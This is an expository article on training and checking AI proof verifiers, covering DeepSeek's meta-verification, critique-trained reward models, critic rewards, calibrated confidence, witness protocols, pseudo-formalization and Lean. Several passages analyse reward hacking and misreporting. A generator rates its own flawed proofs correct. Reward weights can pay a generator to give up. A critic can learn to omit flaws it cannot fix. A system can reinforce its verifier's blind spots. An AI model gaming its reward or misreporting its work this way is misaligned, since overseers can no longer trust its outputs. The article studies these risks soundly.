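This makes the process partly circular. The verifier and meta-verifier produce the labels that train the next verifier, and that verifier's scores train the next generator. The models also share much of their training. Each round's generator starts as a copy of that round's verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's verifying and proof-writing skills.

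A verifier can still improve by training on circular labels. Suppose three of its eight analyses of a proof catch a certain kind of flaw, and the meta-verifier confirms all three. The proof then gets a low score, and training on that score can make the verifier catch such flaws more often in a single attempt. This requires no knowledge from outside the system, because the score comes from combining many of the system's own checks.

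Training can reinforce mistakes that the verifier never catches. If the verifier always overlooked a repeated variable, every analysis of the odd-number proof would report no flaws, and the proof would get a label of 1. In the next round, the verifier would earn full reward for accepting the proof and lose reward for a correct objection. The generator would then earn full reward for writing more proofs with the same mistake. The meta-verifier would have no objection to check, and no expert would see the proof, because experts receive only proofs with at least one confirmed objection.

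A single figure for agreement with experts could hide this problem. If 95% of automatic labels were right, the other 5% could be scattered mistakes or one type of error that the verifier misses every time. It would be more useful to have experts check a random sample of proofs labelled 1 for fatal errors, and to report the error rate separately for each of the two rounds. A higher rate in the second round would suggest that the system was reinforcing its own mistakes.

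### A generator that grades its own proofs

Shao and colleagues also use meta-verification in the generator's reward. They had noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the generator to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, in the same format as the verifier's analyses. If both parts follow the format, the reward is

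$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, calculated in the same way as the reward for a verifier's analysis: the accuracy of the self-assessment's score multiplied by a meta-verification grade. The table covers the case where the verifier scores the proof correctly.

| True score of the proof | Self-assessment | Reward for proof | Reward for self-assessment | Total |
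|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names the real flaw, gives 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Invents a flaw, gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Finds no flaws, gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Names the real flaw, gives 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Finds no flaws, gives 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Invents a minor flaw, gives 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Finds no flaws, gives 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

For a worthless proof, an accurate self-assessment earns 0.24 and a false claim of correctness earns nothing. Without the meta-verification grade, the generator could also earn 0.24 by scoring the proof 0 and giving a made-up reason. Accurately assessing a flawed proof never earns more than writing a correct one, and a generator that finds a minor flaw gains another 0.38 by fixing it before it finishes.

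The self-assessment also lets the generator learn from problems it can't solve. If every proof in a GRPO group scores 0, the proof scores provide no training signal. But an output whose self-assessment correctly identifies the proof's flaw still gets a higher reward than the others, so training can reinforce that self-assessment.

The weights can also reward the generator for giving up, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the generator has an idea for a proof that works with probability $p$ and is otherwise worthless, and it can't tell whether the idea works. Writing the proof out and calling it correct earns $p$ on average, while leaving an obvious gap and admitting it earns 0.24 for certain. When $p$ is below 0.24, the generator therefore does better by giving up openly. A person with one proof to read might prefer that, but a search that samples dozens of proofs benefits more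 from a 20% chance of a correct proof each time than from an admitted failure.

### Refinement and the 64-proof search

A generator that can find its own errors can use them to revise. Shao and colleagues gave their generator its previous proof and self-assessment and had it try again. It made up to eight attempts in total, stopping early if it gave its proof a perfect score. They ran this process 32 times on each of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Final proofs improved on average as they allowed more attempts, and the proofs the generator scored highest were better than average.

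The weakness of this test is that DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The generator had been trained to score well with that verifier and to predict its scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the verifier rewards. DeepSeek's generator also did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, but the same verifier graded those proofs.

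For the hardest problems, the researchers ran a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, the system selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each one with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report a defect. The generator writes a revised proof for each pair, producing up to 512 new proofs. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses. If every new proof also gets 64 analyses, a full round requires about 33,000 analyses.

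The paper describes no step in which a meta-verifier checks these analyses before the generator uses them, so the search depends on the verifying skill the model acquired in training. A false alarm can lead the generator to try to repair a correct step, and it can keep a valid proof from passing. If a model raised false alarms independently in 5% of its analyses, a valid proof would pass all 64 checks only about 4% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would pass about half the time.

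Human experts graded the best proofs from the search, so the contest results avoid the problem of a system grading itself. DeepSeek published them in November 2025:

| Contest | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 118 of 120 |

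The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the generator usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is some evidence that the verifier has no large blind spot in contest mathematics, though it covers only 24 problems.

These scores don't isolate the effect of meta-verification, and a search can raise scores without any such training. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its own proofs of the IMO 2025 problems in a loop, with no new training, and graded the results by hand. The model scored 13 out of 42 on its own, 17 when it checked each whole proof 12 times, and 22 when it also checked smaller and smaller parts. However, each total depends on only six proofs, and the score on one problem fell from 6 points to 4.

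*Reasoning Cache* (2026) also adapts the search, a cycle of writing, checking and revising proofs, for language models other than the one DeepSeek trained for it. It revises the best proofs using their most critical reviews. A fair test of meta-verification would run the same search with two generators that differ only in whether their training included meta-verification.

### Training generators with better verifiers

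Two groups have run comparisons of this kind outside mathematics. In the RM-NLHF experiments, Wang and colleagues compared two verifiers with 7 billion parameters, one trained on verdicts alone and the other also trained on feedback about its critiques. They used each verifier to train a copy of the same small generator for 100 steps. Because the verifiers only compare pairs of answers, they ran a tournament within each group of answers to convert the comparisons into scores.

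Four other language models then compared the two generators on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On average, the generator trained with the critique-trained verifier won 52.33% of comparisons, the other won 39.41%, and the rest were ties. The size of the lead depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Critique-trained verifier's generator wins | Verdict-only verifier's generator wins | Lead |
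|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.70% | 34.40% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.96% | 37.67% | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 49.47% | 43.98% | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.19% | 41.58% | 5.6 |

All four judges prefer the same generator, but two of them by only a modest margin. Length bias can't explain the result, because language models often favor longer answers and the winning generator wrote shorter ones.

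In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues did the same with two 30-billion-parameter verifiers. On creative writing, the generator scored 69.08% when it learned from the verifier trained on explanations and 62.00% when it learned from the one trained only on verdicts. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.22% and 19.10%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that difference may be chance. They think creative writing benefited because its prompts often contain specific demands, such as a word limit or a required element. A verifier that checks these demands is less likely to reward attractive text that doesn't meet them.

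In both experiments, the generator received only the verifier's choices, not its critiques. The results therefore show, as did the comparison by Lai and colleagues, that feedback on explanations can lead to more useful verdicts. They also suggest that benchmark accuracy understates the improvement, since the two RM-NLHF verifiers differed by only 1.9 percentage points in average verdict accuracy, yet their generators were clearly different. But each study reports only one generator per verifier, and reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

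### Choosing and revising answers

Wang and colleagues also tested the RM-NLHF verifiers without training the generator further. In one test, the verifier picked the best of several answers. In another, it wrote critiques of two answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to write a new answer.

| Method | Verifier training | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
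| One answer | None used | 62.92% | 77.13% | 3.39% |
| Best of 2 | Verdicts only | 63.65% | 76.30% | 3.69% |
| Best of 2 | With critique feedback | 64.90% | 76.95% | 3.56% |
| Best of 4 | Verdicts only | 65.45% | 75.77% | 3.93% |
| Best of 4 | With critique feedback | 66.80% | 81.04% | 3.85% |
| Best of 8 | Verdicts only | 65.99% | 75.00% | 4.30% |
| Best of 8 | With critique feedback | 67.60% | 85.98% | 4.64% |
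| Revision from critiques | Verdicts only | 67.01% | 82.32% | 6.55% |
| Revision from critiques | With critique feedback | 68.40% | 87.20% | 7.03% |

On code, the verdict-only verifier picked slightly worse programs when it had more answers to choose from, and its choices were always worse on average than a single random answer. The other verifier's choices improved with more answers. On Arena-Hard, however, the verdict-only verifier was slightly ahead with two or four answers.

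The revision test is the most direct evidence about the text of the critiques. Both versions used the same verifier to select the two answers and the same model to revise them, so only the critiques differed. Revisions based on critiques from the critique-trained verifier scored 1.4, 4.9 and 0.5 points higher on the three benchmarks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the generator, so it could have fixed errors that no critique mentioned. It was instructed to make only the changes that the critiques called for. It could probably have solved most of the MATH-500 problems itself, so a score of only 68.40% suggests that it largely followed this instruction. But the experiment had no control in which Gemini revised the answers without a critique, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over a single answer came from the critiques.

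Zhang and colleagues use explanations to correct images. OmniVerifier-M1 draws a box around an error and writes a short instruction to add, delete or modify something there. An image model makes the edit, and the cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the image, up to ten times. The table shows overall scores on WISE, which tests images that require knowledge of the world, and T2I-CoreBench, which tests complicated prompts.

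| Image system | Verifier | WISE | T2I-CoreBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image with RePlan editing | None | 0.62 | 0.589 |
| Qwen-Image with RePlan editing | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| Qwen-Image with RePlan editing | OmniVerifier-M1 | 0.68 | 0.690 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | None | 0.83 | 0.782 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.787 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OmniVerifier-M1 | 0.88 | 0.800 |

OmniVerifier-M1 helped more than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, especially with the weaker image system. But Qwen3-VL-8B had none of the verifier training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training on boxes from the effect of training on verdicts.

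### Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

A developer could reward an explanation for helping someone fix the work, if that is its purpose. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained critics for creative writing and research reports this way in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They first found that critiques from larger models got higher quality ratings but did little to improve revisions by the same generator. Larger generators improved more than smaller ones when they revised the same drafts with the same critiques. A critique's usefulness therefore depends partly on the model that uses it.

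The critic's reward, TAIScore, is a score from 1 to 10 given by a model that reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, and whether the targeted part improved. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the same generator revises the draft once with each, so differences in the scores mainly reflect the critiques.

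Kim and colleagues also trained one critic only on whether the whole revision was better than the draft, and another only on the quality of the critique. Every critic in the table gave feedback on the same drafts, which an 8-billion-parameter generator then revised. The drafts averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback for the revision | Score | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
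| Generic advice | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critique of a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on improvement alone | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the best gain would have come from revising with no feedback, a control that the RM-NLHF revision test lacks. The remaining 1.8 points depend on the content of the critique, because revising with a critique of the wrong draft gave worse results than revising with none.

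The critic trained on critique quality is the closest to meta-verification, since its reward ignores the revision. It beat the much larger untrained critic here but did worse than TAIScore. The researchers also trained generators to prefer successful revisions over their own drafts. This time the quality-trained critic came slightly behind the large untrained one, with its generator scoring 75.18 against 75.41, while the TAIScore generator scored 75.96. Updating the critic and the generator in turn raised the score to 76.72. In a blind test on 50 prompts, three student annotators preferred the TAIScore generator on 35 and the generator that had learned from the untrained critic on 7.

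Rewarding a proof verifier only for improvement in the revised proof would be risky. A strong generator given the false complaint about 4k+2 might rewrite the whole odd-number proof and use two variables this time, so the verifier would be rewarded for an invented flaw. A weak generator might be unable to repair a real gap, and the verifier would get no reward for finding it. TAIScore guards against the first problem by checking whether the criticism is valid, which is a form of meta-verification.

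The second problem remains because TAIScore still rewards targeted improvement. This encourages the critic to point out flaws that the generator can fix and leave out those it can't. That may be good for revising a short story, but the most important thing to report about a proof is a fatal gap that nobody knows how to repair.

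## Other ways to make automated checking more reliable

Explanation feedback requires more resources and relies on a grading model that makes its own mistakes. Several other methods make verifiers more reliable. Some change how a verifier learns verdicts or how developers use existing models, while others make the objections or the proofs easier to check.

### Better training on verdicts

A reward based only on the verdict gives lucky guesses full credit. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward that penalizes confident guesses when they are wrong. Its 8-billion-parameter verifier reads two answers to a question and rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). A rating of $v$ is converted to a probability $p = 0.1 + 0.08v$ that the answer is right. The cross-entropy reward for that rating is $\log p$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-p)$ if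 it is wrong.

| Rating | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 7.5 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The reward favors ratings that reflect the verifier's actual confidence. A verifier that gives an answer a 50% chance of being right earns −0.69 with a rating of 5, but −1.20 on average with a rating of 10 or 0. At 70%, its best rating is 7.5.

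Garg and colleagues used the ratings to decide when to stop generating answers. Their system writes two answers and continues only if the verifier rates both as wrong. On AIME 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter generator, it reached 77% accuracy using 75% of the tokens majority voting needed. They also gave the verifier's reasoning to models that then wrote a final answer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 65% to 71%, and Qwen3-32B's from 67% to 69%. Explanations can apparently be useful even if nobody scored them in training, although the comparison didn't test giving the models only the ratings.

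Like the plain verdict reward, this reward doesn't discourage false explanations, because it depends only on the ratings. The researchers also left proofs out of the training data, because they kept only problems a program could grade reliably.

Another approach is to show the verifier good critiques before rewarding its verdicts. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small model both a solution and the reference solution, and asked it to explain step by step why the solution was right or wrong. They kept only the critiques that reached the correct verdict. They then trained the verifier to imitate these critiques before training it with reinforcement learning on its verdicts.

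In use, a generator writes 16 solutions and the verifier critiques each one 16 times. Each solution adds 0.15 plus the share of its critiques that approve it to its answer's score, and the highest score wins. Suppose 12 solutions give one answer and only 10% of their critiques approve, while the other four give a different answer and 80% of their critiques approve. The second answer wins with a score of 3.8 to 3.0, even though fewer solutions gave it.

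| Selection method | 1.5-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Verifier after imitation only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Verifier after imitation and verdict training | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Imitation alone barely changed accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks, so most of the gain appeared after verdict training. The researchers found that reinforcement learning worked poorly without the imitation stage, because the base model couldn't write critiques. The comparison with majority voting also favors the verifier, because the verifier writes 256 critiques per question and majority voting uses none.

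The synthetic critiques may also contain false explanations. The model that writes them has the reference solution, so it can easily give the right verdict. A filter that checks only the verdict will therefore remove few critiques with invented errors.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge to give verdicts on proofs, using the human-graded proofs of Dekoninck and colleagues. On a separate set of 204 contest proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the judge on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, half of which had the right answer. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The judge also became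 much stricter, accepting 17% of the solutions with the right answer instead of 67%.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognize poor style, such as missing justifications. Their data contain even simpler cues. A rule based only on whether the word "triangle" appears in the problem and three hyphens in a row appear in the proof was right on 65% of the test proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because the generators often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote more correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections. An explanation reward makes such cues less useful, because the verifier must also name an error in the proof.

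### Better prompts and tools

Changing the prompt can sometimes improve a judge as much as training does. In the same experiments by Mahdavi and colleagues, the untrained judge had an F1 score of 37 with an ordinary prompt and 69 with a strict one. Training the judge with the ordinary prompt also raised its score to 69.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked for prompts that would help smaller models check proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. With ordinary prompts, this ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves without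 reporting the gap.

The researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would prevent these failures. One of the resulting prompts uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Twelve prompts together helped GPT-OSS-120B find all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the model found 108 with the strictest single prompt. A prompt received credit only if the model's objection matched an error that GPT-5 mini had identified with the help of a correct proof. The search therefore used a form of meta-verification to choose prompts without changing the model's weights.

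These prompts rejected too many correct proofs, in one case 37.3% of them. A second search, based only on verdicts, produced twelve calls, with one general prompt run five times and seven specialized prompts run once each. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one of the three test sets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, though any vote over twelve calls should make verdicts more stable.

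Targeted prompts only help a model find errors that it can recognize but wouldn't otherwise look for. The final vote also doesn't test whether the objections are true, so five calls that each invent a different flaw are enough to reject a valid proof.

Tools address a different weakness, language models' mistakes in calculation. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) can write and run Python programs while it checks a solution. It makes one pass from the problem to the answer to check that each step follows, and another from the answer back to the problem to check that the solution satisfies every condition. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples of such checks, keeping only those with the right verdict, and then trained it with a verdict reward on 50,000 more.

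They tested the verifier by having it choose among 128 solutions to each problem.

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier with Python (4B) | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Reward model that scores each step (7B) | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Reward model that scores whole answers (8B) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 36.7% |

The paper highlights a 25.2-point lead over the 8-billion-parameter reward model on MATH-500. The lead over Qwen3-4B is 6.6 points and reflects the combined effects of the tools, the two directions and the training.

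For the odd-number proof, a program could try many values of k and find none that makes 4k+2 odd, which would discourage the false objection. But the reward still depends only on the verdict, so a verifier could run a correct but irrelevant calculation and then reject the proof for a reason the calculation doesn't support.

### Objections that carry their own evidence

A program could also show that 4k+2 does not equal 8 for any whole number k, although 8 is the sum of the odd numbers 3 and 5. This counterexample shows that the proof doesn't cover every pair of odd numbers, and anyone can check it without reading the rest of the proof.

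*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", which is evidence such as a counterexample, a failing test, a contradiction or a particular wrong step in the algebra. A panel of models judges the witness after an optional debate, and people decide when the panel disagrees. For example, the objection "4k+2 is not always even" would fail because no integer k makes 4k+2 odd.

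Missing arguments are harder to demonstrate with a counterexample, so the protocol also lets the critic claim "obscurity", meaning that a gap prevents anyone from checking the answer with reasonable effort. If the judges uphold the claim, the answer fails even if it is correct. The generator must therefore include enough explanation for others to check its answer, which seems reasonable for proofs but may penalize brief, valid ones.

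Marro and colleagues used the protocol to rank eight models at mathematics. The rankings correlated with results on conventional benchmarks and stayed stable when the researchers resampled the data. They also remained consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which gives some support to the idea that checking a specific objection takes less skill than finding it. But rankings can stay the same even if the judges make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes affect all the models similarly.

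A witness requirement is meant to prevent false alarms. It doesn't prevent missed errors, so an answer that survives every critique may still be wrong.

### Proofs divided into blocks

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* changes the proof instead of the objection. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The odd-number proof could become a single block:

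- **Premises:** a and b are odd.
- **Conclusion:** a + b is even.
- **Argument:** Write a = 2k+1 and b = 2k+1. Then a + b = 2(2k+1).

The argument needs a and b to be equal, which isn't among the premises. In a long proof, such a gap may be hard to notice because the premise and the step that misuses it are pages apart. The paper gives an example from an olympiad proof. An early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. This result is later used to conclude that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2.

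A model then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. Another model call reviews all the objections and decides which are serious enough to count. The researchers compared this procedure with having a model read the whole proof at once.

| Test material | Result for whole-proof checking | Result for block checking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 contest proofs, eight runs | Found about 90% of the wrong steps | Found about as many, with 28% fewer false alarms |
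| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Missed roughly 40% of the errors | Missed somewhat fewer, but still roughly 40% |
| 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, one run | Found 54% of the errors | Found 66% of the errors |

On the last set, about three quarters of each method's objections matched a known error, so block checking found more errors without a higher proportion of false alarms. But the difference of 12 percentage points amounts to only about three errors.

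Splitting a proof into steps doesn't by itself make checking more reliable. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge each step separately and accept the proof only if every step passed, and accuracy fell because the model rejected too many correct proofs. In the pseudo-formalization experiments, judging the original steps one by one also did worse than the full method, so the stated premises and the final review of objections seem to matter.

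The rewritten proof may differ from the original. For example, a model could fix the repeated k while rewriting and then approve the corrected version, even though the original still contains the error. To reduce this risk, the researchers have the model compare the two versions repeatedly, but the same model usually does the rewriting, comparing and checking, so it may overlook the same mistake each time.

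### Formal proof in Lean

Lean removes the need for a language model to judge the argument. In *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes how a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs from untrusted sources. A language model can write the proof by any method, and false explanations can't influence the kernel.

Translating research mathematics into Lean used to take experts months or years. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Lean is therefore now a practical alternative for much more of mathematics than when Shao and colleagues trained their verifier.

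The remaining question is whether the formal statement says what the author meant. These are two possible statements for the odd-number example:

```lean
theorem all_pairs (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)

theorem equal_pairs (k : ℤ) : Even ((2*k + 1) + (2*k + 1))
```

Both statements are true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of either. But the second covers only pairs of equal numbers, which is the same mistake as in the flawed proof. Someone still has to notice that it isn't the intended theorem.

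This problem arose with the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean. According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the claim. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result.

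The Xena post recommends tests to run on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. The kernel itself has also had a bug that could make it accept invalid proofs. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error came with Lean code.

Checking a formal proof is also a different task from grading written work. Lean can confirm that the sum of two odd numbers is even, but this doesn't make the flawed proof valid. A failed attempt to formalize a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, since the translation may be at fault. And Lean can't judge whether an advertisement is persuasive.

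Some Lean experts worry about formalizing too quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that a poorly planned effort to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

### How reliable proof graders are now

Many proofs still have no formal version, so the reliability of ordinary graders matters. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had accepted 7 of 48 critically flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this. Such an error rate is especially harmful when correct proofs are rare. If 5% of proofs are correct and a grader accepts all of them, plus 7 in every 48 flawed ones, almost three quarters of the proofs it accepts will be flawed.

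*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, from October 2026, tests newer models on the harder task of giving each proof the right grade from 0 to 7. The researchers produced 48 proofs by planting errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It penalizes a miss by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts 16 times as much as a grade one point off.

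| Grader | Information provided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.76 |
| Every model tested | Reference solution and marking scheme | Below 0.70 |
| Best model | Problem and proof only | 0.53 |

The last row is closest to how a proof verifier is trained, usually without a reference solution. It suggests that these models were still unreliable at fine grading. However, the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and planted errors may differ from those that generators make. Accepting or rejecting a proof is also easier than choosing among eight grades, though models in the tests by Kong and colleagues accepted many invalid proofs.

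The researchers improved some graders without further training by having them check explanations. Their method, MABGrader, prompts a model to write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. Over 16 rounds, the same model then rates how fair the justifications are, concentrating on the most promising or least tested grades. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts rose from 0.46, using a majority vote over 16 ordinary judgments with the best prompt, to 0.63 with MABGrader. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.41 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. The method depends on a reference solution and a marking scheme.

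### Combining methods and comparing their costs

Most of these methods could work alongside explanation feedback. Synthetic critiques could prepare a verifier for training after a meta-verifier removes those that report nonexistent errors. A meta-verifier could also run programs to test calculations, and could check an objection against a single block instead of a whole proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes verifier training as complementary to its method but leaves the combination to future work.

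Witnesses, such as counterexamples, could make explanation rewards more accurate, because a meta-verifier is less likely to misjudge a counterexample than a general complaint. But if the verifier were rewarded only for objections with counterexamples, it would learn not to report real gaps that lack one. For example, a proof may fail to show that a minimum exists but still reach a true conclusion, in which case there is no counterexample. The reward would therefore also need to cover precisely described gaps.

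For graded confidence, multiplying the reward by an explanation score, as DeepSeek does with its verdict reward, would favor worse explanations because cross-entropy rewards are negative. A confident, correct rating would earn −0.11 with a perfect explanation but 0 with a false explanation that scores 0. Adding a bonus for a sound explanation avoids this problem.

The methods also incur their costs at different times.

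| Method | Training | Work to check one answer or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation feedback | Reinforcement learning, with extra calls to grade explanations | One check |
| Graded confidence | Reinforcement learning | One check for each pair of answers |
| Synthetic critiques | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 16 critiques |
| Targeted prompts | None | 12 calls |
| Two-way checking with Python | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Two checks, each with several steps |
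| Pseudo-formalization | None | Rewriting, one call per block and a final review, often repeated |
| Lean | None | Formalization, a mechanical check and a review of the statement |

None of these studies compares its method with explanation feedback at equal compute. The pseudo-formalization experiments use equal numbers of runs, but each run of block checking takes many more calls than reading the proof once. The MABGrader comparison is closer to equal compute, with 16 rounds against 16 votes, but MABGrader also requires generating the eight justifications.

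A fair test could start with one model and give each method the same total compute, including training. The result would probably depend on how many proofs the verifier has to check. Training a generator may require millions of checks, which spreads the compute used to train the verifier over many proofs, but also means that making twelve calls per proof takes a lot of compute. For a single important theorem, twelve calls take little compute, and a formal proof may be worth the extra work.
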